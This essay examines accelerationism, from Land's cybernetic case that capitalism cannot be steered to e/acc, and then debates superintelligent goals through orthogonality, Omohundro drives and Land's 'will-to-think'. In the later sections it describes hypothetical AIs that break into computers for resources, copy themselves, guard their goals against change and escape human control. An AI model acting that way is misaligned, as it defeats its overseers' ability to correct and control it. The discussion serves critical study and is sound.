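# Accelerationism and the Deliberate Steering of Technology, with the Case of AI

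## What do accelerationists claim, and what does steering mean?

Accelerationism is a family of views that societies should intensify technological and capitalist change or let it run unrestrained. Accelerationists disagree about much else. They include Marxists who want to get beyond capitalism, as well as engineers and investors who want more of it. The English philosopher Nick Land, the best-known accelerationist, thinks that what people want makes little difference to the course of this change.

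Their opponents believe in steering, which means deliberate collective choice over which technologies people develop, how fast, and under what rules. Without steering, the course of technology results from many separate purchases, investments and inventions, and nobody chooses it. Examples of steering include a treaty that bans a class of weapon, a licensing scheme for new drugs, and a public research budget. Research budgets usually speed up development, so steering is not the same as stopping, and someone can favour it while being enthusiastic about technology.

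Scholars of accelerationism often define it more narrowly. Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), defined it as the argument that "the only way out is the way through", meaning that people must push capitalism to its most extreme point before they can overcome it. In his 2025 essay *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the critic Benjamin Noys, who gave the view its name, also ties it to a postcapitalist future. By either definition, an investor who simply wants more capitalism is not an accelerationist. But Noys also describes the pro-business movement of the 2020s as a return of accelerationism, so the wider definition fits current usage.

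### Positive and negative feedback

The central idea of accelerationism is feedback, a concept from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects that process.

Engineers call feedback negative when the response opposes the change that triggered it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when the room warms past the setting. The governor of a steam engine controls speed in the same way. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine's shaft. If the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and pull a linkage that narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it runs too slowly, the weights drop and the valve opens again.

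In positive feedback, a change causes a further change in the same direction. "Positive" here describes the direction of the effect, not whether it is good. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until within a second or so a howl fills the room.

Not every positive loop runs away. If each extra unit of growth causes another half unit, the additions are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total, including the first unit, settles at two. If each unit causes more than one further unit, the additions get bigger every round, and growth continues until something else limits it, as when a fire runs out of fuel. Saying that a process is running away is therefore a claim about how strong the loop is, as well as that it exists.

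In a 2017 essay that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) republished, Land uses the thermostat and the governor as models for whatever holds a society in place. He describes modernity as a positive circuit, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. For example, a larger market makes a larger factory worth building, the factory lowers the price of its goods, and the lower price enlarges the market. Writers in this tradition often use "techno-capital" to mean technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing system.

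### The lineage of the idea

Land quotes Karl Marx's speech *On the Question of Free Trade* as an early piece of accelerationism. Marx gave it to the Democratic Association of Brussels on 9 January 1848, soon after England had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain. Manufacturers had promised workers cheap bread. Marx replied that cheap bread would let employers cut wages, and that machinery would go on replacing people whatever the tariff. He cited 36 Manchester factories where the number of cotton spinners fell from 1,088 in 1829 to 448 in 1841, while the 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had. He said free trade meant freedom for capital, and he expected workers to suffer under it. He supported it anyway because he thought it would drive the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hasten the revolution, whereas protective duties conserved the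 existing order.

The vocabulary of accelerationism came later, from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They used the word deterritorialization for the dissolving of social codes and boundaries that tie people and things to one place and one use. For example, privatization turns land into something that can be bought and sold. A peasant who has lost his land, his tools, and the support of his household and guild becomes a worker who is free to go anywhere but has to sell his labour to live. Wealth takes the abstract form of money, which can be invested in anything. On their account, capitalism began when such workers and money came together. They called the opposite process reterritorialization, in which states and other powers impose new codes on people and things that the old ones no longer bind.

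In a passage that later accelerationists often quote, Deleuze and Guattari asked which path is the revolutionary one. The economist Samir Amin had advised Third World countries to withdraw from the world market. They wondered whether the revolutionary path might instead be to go further into the market and its dissolving effects, and to "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche.

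Deleuze and Guattari put this as a question, followed by a "perhaps". Shaviro thinks that readers have taken the passage out of context and given it a much broader meaning than they intended. The surrounding pages support him, since Deleuze and Guattari insist there that capitalism was an accident. Ancient Rome had everything capitalism seems to require, including private land, great fortunes, production for sale and dispossessed producers, but it developed a regime based on slavery. They say the meeting of free workers and money capital "might not have taken place". Land drops most of this caution. In the essay on Obsolete Capitalism, he treats the passage as a recommendation and equates deterritorialization with runaway positive feedback.

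Land had been working on this equation since the 1990s at the University of Warwick. He was the leading figure in its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students who mixed French philosophy with science fiction and electronic dance music. Monoskop's *Accelerationism*, a bibliography of the movement, includes "Cyberpositive" (1994), which Land wrote with Sadie Plant and whose title refers to the positive loop, and "Meltdown", which Land first presented at a Warwick conference in May 1994.

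None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. Noys popularized the name in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, where he used it to criticize *Anti-Oedipus* and other French works of the 1970s that proposed to turn capitalism against itself. He summed up their position as "the worse the better". Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) dates the coinage slightly earlier, to a circle of bloggers in the late 2000s. Some people still use the word in a sense close to Noys's summary, for the tactic of making capitalism worse to provoke a revolution against it. Others, on the far right, use it for terrorism meant to bring on the collapse of society, a usage that shares only a name with the arguments about technology.

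In 2013 Williams and Srnicek adopted the label for themselves in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They called for an "alternative modernity" that neoliberalism, the market-led order of recent decades, could not produce. Their position, left accelerationism, is that society should keep capitalism's technology, advance it, and direct it to post-capitalist ends. By 2017, Land reported, a younger group were calling themselves unconditional accelerationists. They hold that no political programme, left or right, controls the process, and that nobody should attach one to it.

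Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came out of technology circles on Twitter. A user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it there in May 2022, according to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They urge the fastest possible growth of technology, energy use and AI, and appeal to physics to justify this. A note to the original version made the debt to Warwick explicit by mentioning Land's founding text, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

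### Four claims that come apart

Accelerationist writing tends to run together four claims that are logically separate:

1. The process of technological and capitalist growth drives itself.
2. Nobody can steer it.
3. Steering does more harm than good.
4. Where the process leads is good, or humans have no standing to veto it.

The claim that the process drives itself is causal, so its defenders have to show that growth in technology and markets produces further growth. They also have to show that this effect is stronger than whatever dampens it, such as scarce resources, satisfied demand, or research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The evidence comes from economic history and measured growth rates.

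People can sometimes steer a process that feeds on itself. A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom can set off others, and its operators hold the reaction steady with control rods. The governor on a steam engine is also a form of steering, added to keep the engine from running too fast. The evidence on whether people can steer technology is the record of bans, moratoria and treaties, and of what happened after people tried them. The answer also depends on who is trying to steer. One company or one country may be unable to change the course of a technology that all of them together could change.

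Judging whether steering does more harm than good requires comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. The estimate has to count the benefits that arrive late or never, the disasters avoided, and the mistakes and abuses of the people in control. The claim that steering deprives people of benefits fits awkwardly with the claim that nobody can steer. A failed attempt at control can still waste money or give officials power they should not have, but it cannot deprive the world of a technology it fails to hold back. Anyone who blames regulation for cures that never reached patients therefore accepts that regulation changes what people invent.

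The remaining claim is about values, and it combines two ideas that need different arguments. The first is that the destination is good, which requires an account of what makes a future good and for whom. The founding text of e/acc argues this way. It looks forward to intelligence spreading to the stars and professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", in a passage that a commenter quoted under the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. The second idea is that humans should have no veto, which means that their approval is not the test. Land writes of the process, in the essay on Obsolete Capitalism, that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master", and he does not add that the outcome will be pleasant or just. No growth statistic could establish either idea, though facts about where the process is heading matter a good deal to the first.

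People can hold some of these claims without the others. Someone may believe that AI development drives itself and that nobody can steer it, yet dread it because she does not think it leads anywhere good. An economist may believe that governments can redirect technology but nearly always do it badly. A third person might agree with e/acc that machine successors to humanity would be welcome but disagree with most of its other claims, because he thinks progress is so fragile that it would stall without public money.

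The two claims about how the process works don't give a reason to speed it up either. If the process drives itself and nobody can affect its course, urging it on is as pointless as resisting it. A recommendation to accelerate, or even to stand aside, also requires the claim about harm or the claim about value.

### Who holds which claim

Two positions in the table below are partly or wholly outside accelerationism. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralization. Advocates of a slowdown want developers to build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, more slowly than they otherwise would. Each row gives a camp's typical view, though some people in every camp depart from it.

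| Position | The process drives itself | Nobody can steer it | Steering does more harm than good | The destination is good, or humans have no veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Land | Yes | Yes | Beside the point; it can only delay | No human veto; the process has no purpose but itself |
| Left accelerationism | In part; capitalism also holds technology back | No | No, if it serves post-capitalist ends | No; people have to choose the destination |
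| Unconditional accelerationism | Yes | Yes | Beside the point | No human programme applies |
| E/acc | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | Good, even if intelligence leaves biology behind |
| D/acc | In part | No | Centralized control often does; favouring defence does not | No; it depends on which technologies come first |
| Advocates of a slowdown | Often yes, through competition | No | No, for frontier AI | No |

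The e/acc position on whether anyone can steer technology is the least clear. The movement presents growth as almost a law of nature, which suggests that resistance is futile. But in a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos described AI safety advocates and others who "seek to control our lives" as a negative force for the advance of civilization, which implies that their efforts have some effect.

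## Why does Nick Land think capitalism cannot be steered?

Land made his case between the early 1990s and 2017, in very different styles. He wrote "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", which mix argument with science fiction and invented jargon, while he was a philosophy lecturer at Warwick. Both are in his collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He left Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai, according to a profile by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona. "Teleoplexy", a dense theoretical essay, came out in 2014. He makes the case most plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), which contrasts capitalism with thermostats and steam governors.

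Together these texts contain an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Commerce and industry stimulate each other in a positive feedback loop.
2. As the loop tightens, it depends less and less on anything outside it.
3. The loop has no purpose except its own growth, whatever people wanted when they started it.
4. People supply the labour, ownership and demand that the loop needs for now, but they do not control it, and one day it will do without them.
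5. As the process speeds up, people have less time to make decisions about it.
6. Therefore any deliberate attempt to steer it comes too late.

Land's conclusion that capitalism cannot be steered depends mainly on the loop, its growing independence and the shrinking time for decisions. His premises about purpose and humanity's temporary role matter more to his view that humans have no veto.

Land's first premise draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, whom he cites at the start of the Urbanomic excerpt from his 2014 essay *Teleoplexy*. Böhm-Bawerk called production roundabout when people put off consumption to improve their tools. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week, but he catches more every week after, and the surplus can feed him while he builds a boat. Making the net is both saving and technical improvement. Land concludes that once growth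 has taken off, technology and economics hardly differ, and he calls the combination "techonomic".

Bitcoin is Land's later example of a loop that runs without outside support. Miners run computers that solve puzzles to confirm transactions, and the software pays them in new coins. Land points out in his book *Crypto-Current*, quoted in 421's *Nick Land*, that anyone who exploits the system for profit automatically reinforces its technical operation. No central bank has to keep it going. But even Bitcoin has a governor in its software, which makes the puzzles harder when miners add computers, to keep new batches of transactions arriving about every ten minutes.

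Land draws on a theory about the origin of life for his idea that humanity is a "temporary host". The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves. In his account, the crystals helped to assemble the components of DNA, which then copied itself better than they did and took over. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that machines might replace biological life in the same way, and Land quotes him at length in "Machinic Desire". The clay theory is still speculative, and even if it is true, it shows only that a host can be replaced, not that humans will be.

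### How means turn into ends

People build factories, banks and armies to get things such as comfort or safety. In "Monkey Business", a post on his blog Xenosystems, Land argues that people in modern societies instead adjust their goals to what these tools require. He was answering Michael Anissimov, a fellow member of the anti-democratic neoreactionary movement, who held that the economy must serve something beyond itself.

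Suppose a king wants cannon to defend his realm. He needs foundries to make them, and the foundries need coal, roads, credit and trained engineers. A few generations later, his successors are arranging schools, taxes and foreign policy to keep industry competitive, and any of them who refuses loses the next war. None of them chose industrial growth as a goal, but they can now choose only policies that support it.

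Land applies the same reasoning to the rich. In "Machinic Desire" he considers a capitalist who has $10 billion and is striving to double it. The second $10 billion would buy little that the first could not. Land thinks "greed" is the wrong word for this striving, because the capitalist is acting as a component in a mechanism for expanding capital. He calls people's actual desires, for status, sex and comfort, "monkey business", and he thinks capitalism caters to them as a disguise.

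Competition makes this kind of reversal plausible, especially between armies or between firms that go bankrupt if they fall behind. But the reversal is far from complete. Households still buy more than half of what the world economy produces. People in rich countries also work far fewer hours a year than people there did in 1870, although longer hours would produce more. They have taken part of the gains from growth as leisure, which they could not have done if a system with no purpose but growth fully controlled them.

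### Why Land equates capitalism with artificial intelligence

Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI", as d'Ancona reports, and he means this as more than a metaphor. A market takes in information through prices, and firms act on it. Firms that guess badly lose money and close, while those that guess well get more money to act with. The system corrects itself and solves problems in this way, though nobody in it understands the whole. In "Machinic Desire", Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy's infrastructure. When computers take over trading, design and research, he sees an existing intelligence moving from slow human parts to fast artificial ones.

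Because Land identifies AI with capitalism, he thinks the laboratories that build it are only one part of it. Investors, customers and the governments that compete for industry are also parts, so a government that tried to control AI as it might control an ordinary invention, by controlling the laboratories, would be part of what it was trying to control.

In "Machinic Desire" he also describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". This can be read as a claim about the effects of present expectations, with nothing travelling back in time. A company's share price depends on profits it has not yet made. If investors expect a technology to succeed, they fund it, and the funding makes success more likely. Land gives hype as an example in another 1990s essay, "Hypervirus", where he writes that anticipating a trend accelerates it. But expectations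 are often wrong, as they are in investment bubbles.

Land calls the whole process teleoplexy, a combination of teleology (explanation by purpose) and complexity. He defines it as "(self reinforcing) cybernetic intensification", as quoted in a review of *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* on the website Neon Vagabond. The process seems to have a goal although nobody gave it one, much as eyes evolved without a designer. Things spread if they help growth, and Land thinks intelligence helps it most.

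Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian article on Land's concept of capital, finds a contradiction in this view. If capital moves to its own rhythm beyond human understanding, Land has no grounds for saying where it is going. It might lead nowhere or obstruct itself. Land could reply that he is describing a tendency, and that we can know its general direction without understanding every detail. That reply would justify expecting intelligence to increase where it is profitable, but not confidence that the tendency will overcome every obstacle.

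In *Capitalism as Singularity*, the introduction to a podcast interview about his reading of Land, Vincent Le takes further the idea that capitalism and AI are identical. A technological singularity usually means a future moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, but the interview covers why it "has already happened". If capitalism itself was the singularity, the factory laws of the nineteenth century and every later regulation came after it. Land would have to say that none of them made a lasting difference, because otherwise such a singularity is compatible with a good deal of steering.

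### When does a regulator lose control?

A small model shows what Land's argument requires. Let x be the size of some activity, and let it grow by a share g in each period. A regulator has a target size, x*, and in each period removes a share k of whatever exceeds the target:

x(t+1) = x(t) + g·x(t) − k·(x(t) − x*)

Suppose the activity starts at its target of 100 and grows by 10 per cent a period, so g = 0.10. In the first period it reaches 110. In the second, growth adds 11 and a regulator with k = 0.20 removes a fifth of the excess over the target, which is 2, so the activity reaches 119. With a weaker regulator, k = 0.05, the reduction is 0.5 and the activity reaches 120.5, so the difference between the two is small at first.

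| Period | Stronger regulator (k = 0.20) | Weaker regulator (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 119 | 120.5 |
| 10 | 165 | 226 |
| 50 | 199 | 2,193 |

Under the stronger regulator, the activity settles at 200, where growth adds 20 each period and the regulator removes 20. Under the weaker one, it never settles, and its growth rate approaches 5 per cent a period. The activity settles only if k is greater than g. Even the stronger regulator leaves the activity at twice the target, so control can prevent a runaway and still disappoint the people who wanted it.

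A regulator can also fail because it is slow. If the stronger regulator acts on figures up to five periods old, the activity still settles at 200, though with the longer delays it first swings above and below that level. If the figures are six periods old, the swings, which engineers call hunting, get wider each time, because the regulator keeps cutting after a boom has ended and is still cutting too little when the next one begins.

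This makes Land's premise about time precise. If a period lasts a year, a law that takes a year to respond is one period late, and the regulator keeps control. If the process speeds up until a period lasts two months, the same law is six periods late and control fails, even though the regulator removes the same share of the excess as before. Land welcomes such failures, and in his blog post "Re-Accelerationism" he suggests provoking control systems into overcorrecting until growth escapes them. But repeated overcorrection produces crashes as well as booms, so the regulator's failure does not guarantee the endless growth that Land expects.

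Land's premise that decision time is shrinking requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, which needs evidence. An economy that grows at a steady 5 per cent doubles about every 14 years, and because each doubling takes equally long, legislators do not run out of time. In the 2017 essay, Land calls the shrinking of decision time a "definite probability", but he gives no figures.

Land gave dates in "Meltdown": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap between them halves each time, from 256 years to one, so the series could never get past 2012. Land wrote beneath the list, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Tuomas treats the list as a prophecy that plainly failed. The failure refutes the timetable but leaves open whether the general mechanism is right. It also shows how easily a neat curve can mislead. Tuomas also thought the idea of a singularity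 had lost its force, but he was writing in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and that claim looks weaker now.

So the existence of a feedback loop isn't enough to establish Land's conclusion. He also has to show that real institutions are too weak or too slow. His evidence in "Meltdown" is a list of powers that tried to contain world commerce and fell: the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's Continental System, Germany's Second and Third Reichs, and the Soviet International. But armies defeated most of them, and a communist planned economy equipped one of the largest armies that defeated the Third Reich. The states that replaced these powers taxed and regulated far more than governments had in 1800. Land's list also barely covers the historical evidence on whether societies have held back particular technologies.

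A line at the start of the same essay suggests a better reason for pessimism. Land writes that deregulation and the state "arms-race each other into cyberspace". A government that restrains an industry may lose tax revenue and military strength to a rival that does not. In the model's terms, competition between states keeps k low. This is a serious obstacle to steering, but it depends on whether governments can make and enforce agreements.

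### A definition that rules out counterexamples

Land defines capital in a way that protects his thesis from such evidence. In the 2017 essay he writes that anything which consistently feeds social and historical acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He uses this definition to dismiss left accelerationism in a sentence, since a socialist programme that sped up technology would count as capital.

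If capital is whatever speeds up history, nobody could ever find an example of people steering it. A public laboratory that speeds up technology is part of capital, whoever funds it. Land counts a law that slows technology down among the "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", which he considers only temporary. His thesis survives both cases, but only as the claim that whatever speeds up history speeds up history. It is no longer about companies, markets and private property, which are what most readers understand by capitalism.

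In the 2017 essay, Land also expects people who notice the acceleration to say that they have to do something, and he answers in advance, "You're finally saying that now?" He counts any discussion of the problem as a sign that it is too late, so no argument could count against him. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Land and his followers, objects that his position "immunizes itself against reasons".

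Land could reply that biologists also define things by what they do. They measure an organism's fitness by how well it reproduces, and the theory of natural selection is not empty, because they can also find out which traits help organisms reproduce. The comparison is fair, but it means Land needs an independent way to measure capital. He looks for one in "Teleoplexy". According to *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital*, Non.copyriot's commentary on the essay, he proposes using economic quantities such as productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital assets, as measured by financial markets.

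With a measure like that, his thesis could turn out to be false. For example, a government might hold productivity growth in one industry below its earlier rate for decades, or shift investment from one technology to another. Non.copyriot also reports that Land names forces that could hold the process back, including states, intelligence agencies and corporations. If they can, they have some influence over it, though how much and for how long remains in dispute.

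### Does capital need people?

Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, argues that Land overlooks how much capital relies on the institutions he attacks. Land uses "the Cathedral" as a term of abuse for the universities, media and officials who set respectable opinion in the West. Wark points out that the Cathedral designed and built the internet. Wark also argues that capital needs borders, which keep labour in poor countries cheap by stopping workers from moving to where wages are higher. Land's own early work supports this second point. Wark notes that in the 1980s Land described a capitalism that hides behind borders and police.

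Land would probably answer that states only ever held capitalism back. In *The Thirst for Annihilation*, his book on the French writer Georges Bataille, he argued that capitalism had never existed as "an achieved system" because political intervention had always restrained competition (quoted in Lyddon, *notes towards an accelerationist theology*). On this view, critics who point to the state's role are describing an unfinished capitalism.

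This answer seriously weakens his argument. If politics has always restrained capitalism, then capitalism has only ever grown under restraint, and history contains no example of the pure process he describes. The answer also suggests that people can restrain capitalism, since by his own account they always have. States also support capitalism. Without courts to enforce contracts and laws to define ownership, the factory in Land's loop could not borrow money or be confident of payment for its goods.

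China makes this difficulty worse. In "Meltdown" Land praises its Special Economic Zones, areas where the Communist Party allowed market rules that it did not allow elsewhere. Wark describes how Land returned to the subject in a guidebook to the 2010 Shanghai World Expo, which credits China's "wisest leaders" with freeing its productive forces. The party concentrated on Shenzhen in the 1980s and opened Shanghai to similar development in the 1990s. Officials chose which cities to open, in what order and under what rules. Land might say that the party merely stopped resisting, but those choices were a form of steering, even though they were aimed at faster growth.

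Wark also objects that Land never follows up the question of property. "Meltdown" describes artificial intelligence as a captive that someone owns, which implies that ownership limits what the technology can do and for whom. Wark asks, "what if this is not capitalism anymore?" and suggests that a new ruling class now profits by owning information that other people produce. If so, the rules of ownership matter a great deal, and legislatures write those rules. Land claims in "Machinic Desire" that human ownership has become as nominal as democratic sovereignty. That is a fair description of many small shareholders, but not of a founder who holds most of the votes in a company and can decide what it builds.

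Tuomas argues that Land overlooks work, because capital cannot circulate without human labour and workers can still stop it by striking. Land has a good answer in "Meltdown", where he describes technology under capitalism as a substitute for activity that employers count as wage costs. Each successful strike raises those costs and gives employers another reason to buy machines. But workers keep their bargaining power as long as employers need some tasks that machines cannot do, so the strength of his answer depends on how likely full automation is. Capital also still depends on people as buyers. Firms can sell machines to other firms for a long time, but at present much of that investment pays off only when a person eventually buys something.

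Tuomas's main criticism is that Land leaves out whatever complicates or slows capitalism's acceleration. He says Land neglects half of Deleuze and Guattari's account, in which capitalism restores boundaries as it dissolves them, and points to the recent return of hard borders and traditional family politics. Land would call these reactions mere delays. Tuomas also thinks the growth that Land celebrates could heat the planet enough to stop acceleration before it reaches any singularity. His example is Bitcoin mining, which uses a lot of electricity. Climate change is harder for Land to dismiss, because it comes from the growth itself and doesn't depend on government action. But if it did end the acceleration, that wouldn't show that anyone can steer capitalism.

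### Does deliberation always come too late?

People can decide on a rule in advance and let it operate automatically, so they do not have to deliberate at the moment of danger. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when share prices fall by more than a set percentage in a day. Prices move in fractions of a second, but the rule still works because regulators and exchanges settled it beforehand, after months of argument.

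Land replies to this too, writing in "Machinic Desire" that "the future of runaway processes derides all precedent". This means that people who make rules for the next crisis will be thinking of the last one. His argument therefore applies better to technologies that behave unexpectedly than to dangers that recur. Even with an unfamiliar technology, a rule can refer to speed or scale instead of a particular harm. For example, a law might require developers to stop and report whenever a system exceeds a certain size, even if nobody knows what the system will do. The pause would give people time to deliberate, if they could enforce it and their competitors stopped too.

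## Would a more intelligent machine have aims worth deferring to?

If machines escaped human control, much would depend on their aims. Someone who expects more intelligent minds to have better aims might accept the loss of control, as a weak chess player might let a grandmaster choose the moves. But the weak player can trust the grandmaster only because they want the same side to win.

Land thinks a superintelligent machine would aim to become still more intelligent, and that people have no good reason to insist on any other aim. Many AI safety researchers think such a machine could have almost any aim.

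### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the researchers' view the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, so that a mind can move along one without moving along the other.

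The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality, as an atheist can understand a religion, and have no wish to act on it. Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on making paperclips. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

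The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is only that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that creating such an agent is no harder than pursuing its goal. The difference matters because such agents could be possible but still very unlikely.

An intelligent machine would probably want certain things as means to its final goal, whatever that goal was. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described these wants, now known as Omohundro drives. His website, Self-Aware Systems, illustrates them with a robot that wants only to play good chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other people's computers. It also has a reason to improve its own program and to copy itself. But it will usually not want to change its goal, because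 it would play less chess if it stopped caring about the game.

Omohundro (2008) thought these drives would be hard to suppress. He expected outside limits on self-improvement to start an arms race between the machine and the people imposing them. If engineers instead gave the machine a revulsion against changing its own code, it would still benefit from better code and would look for a way to get those benefits without triggering the revulsion.

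### Land's argument for intelligence as its own goal

Land accepts the Omohundro drives and denies that there are any higher goals. In his post "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, people love sweet food for its own sake because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit got more energy and left more descendants. Land concludes that the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

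Land then argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gets better at everything, including further improvement. He claims that such a mind "will out-compete one that directs itself towards any other goals whatsoever". On this argument, only minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake will remain over time.

In another post, "Stupid Monsters", he argues that the paperclip machine isn't a believable superintelligence. A mind that could redesign itself would examine its goals as well as its methods, and he doubts it would keep a goal as petty as making paperclips. As evidence he points out that evolution "designed" humans to spread their genes, yet humans use contraception.

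Land's fullest statement is the post "Will-to-Think", which reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. The story shows why an agent would normally protect its present goals. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee, because only someone who has taken it could follow the reasoning behind the change.

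For Land, the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence". He calls the desire to take the intelligence-raising pill the will-to-think. He thinks refusing the pill is self-defeating, because anyone who weighs whether to trust thinking is already trusting it, and because people who refuse to become more intelligent will eventually lose to those who accept. He concludes that people can get what they consistently want only through Pythia, his name (after the oracle at Delphi) for an intelligence with no purpose beyond itself.

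None of this guarantees that humans will survive. Land dismisses that worry as no argument against the truth of his view, and he is right that a forecast can be frightening and still come true. But whether people should help create such a machine depends on what they want, so the prospect of extinction is highly relevant to that decision.

### Do useful drives replace final goals?

Land's account of where values come from counts against his conclusion. If the love of sweetness began as a means and became an end, it is now an end that isn't on the list of Omohundro drives. The same goes for music, friendship and parents' love for adopted children. A desire's origin doesn't show whether people still want the thing only as a means.

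The example of contraception has a similar weakness. It shows that a process can produce intelligent beings who do not share its "goal", but humans instead acquired a jumble of desires, including food, sex, company, status and curiosity. Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue that developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend, and it supports his fear at least as well as it supports Land's prediction.

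Land also says that looking outside nature for "sovereign purposes" cannot succeed. Pollack, a conservative blogger, calls this a statement of faith. He argues that a purpose above nature would have to come from God, and that Land cannot know there is no God. He adds that if Land is right, nothing obliges anyone to serve intelligence either, and people are free to choose their own goals. This seems correct, because if the universe has no built-in purposes, people have no built-in duty to create a greater mind. Pollack would choose goals like the health and happiness of human societies.

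Land lists Omohundro's drives as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He leaves out the drive to keep one's goals unchanged, which follows from the same reasoning and conflicts with his conclusion. The chess robot protects its goal of playing chess for the same reason that it protects its power supply. If Land accepts this reasoning for the other drives, he needs to explain why it fails for goal preservation.

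Land's best available reason is competition. Suppose that a machine that reinvests everything grows its resources by 10 per cent a period, while a rival that spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips each period grows by only 9 per cent. Land's prediction holds against a rival like this, because the machine that reinvests everything has about two and a half times as much after 100 periods and more than 9,000 times as much after 1,000.

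But a paperclip maximizer that thinks ahead would reinvest everything in becoming more intelligent for as long as it had rivals, and start making paperclips only after it had beaten them. Until then it would act exactly like a machine that wanted only intelligence, and competition cannot eliminate a goal that doesn't affect behaviour.

Land's defenders answer that keeping a goal uses resources, because the machine has to guard it against accidental change and work out what it means as its understanding of the world improves. That is a fair point, but the amount matters. If keeping the goal took a millionth of the machine's resources each period, a rival without that burden would be less than a tenth of one per cent ahead after 1,000 periods. Luck or a small head start could easily outweigh that lead. Nobody knows the real amount, and Land does not estimate it.

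Gandhi has options besides swallowing the pill and staying as he is. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, take a smaller dose and see what happens, or spend some years working out which changes to his values he would count as improvements. All of these involve thinking. Land could reply that a rival who swallows the whole pill at once will win, but then his argument rests on competition again rather than on a contradiction in Gandhi's caution.

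### Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to the question by reviewing a book of Land's posts. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that both sides are wrong. She rejects strong orthogonality because becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values. She also rejects the diagonality thesis, her reconstruction of Land's view, which holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, intelligence influences an agent's goals but does not fully determine them.

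Taylor's most persuasive argument is that an agent has to state its goals in terms of some picture of what exists, and intelligent agents keep revising that picture. Someone who wants to save his soul, for example, might come to believe that there are no souls. He could decide that he had really cared about his character, or about living on in other people's memories, or he could drop the goal. His old goal doesn't determine which of these is correct. Taylor thinks a superintelligence would have similar trouble with the concept of a paperclip, which is natural for a creature of roughly human intelligence but awkward for a mind that describes the world in terms of some future physics.

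She also argues that beliefs and values are harder to separate than the orthogonality thesis assumes. In standard rational choice theory, an agent multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the value of what would happen in that state, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Taylor shows that an agent could raise the probability of a state, lower the values attached to it by the same factor, and still make all the same choices.

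For example, Ann thinks the chance of rain is one in five. Ben gives rain twice the weight relative to dry weather, so he puts the chance at one in three, but he cares half as much as she does about what happens when it rains.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in rain | 8 | 4 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in dry weather | 7 | 7 |
| Value of no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
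| Value of no umbrella in dry weather | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value with umbrella | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Expected value without umbrella | 8.0 | 6.7 |

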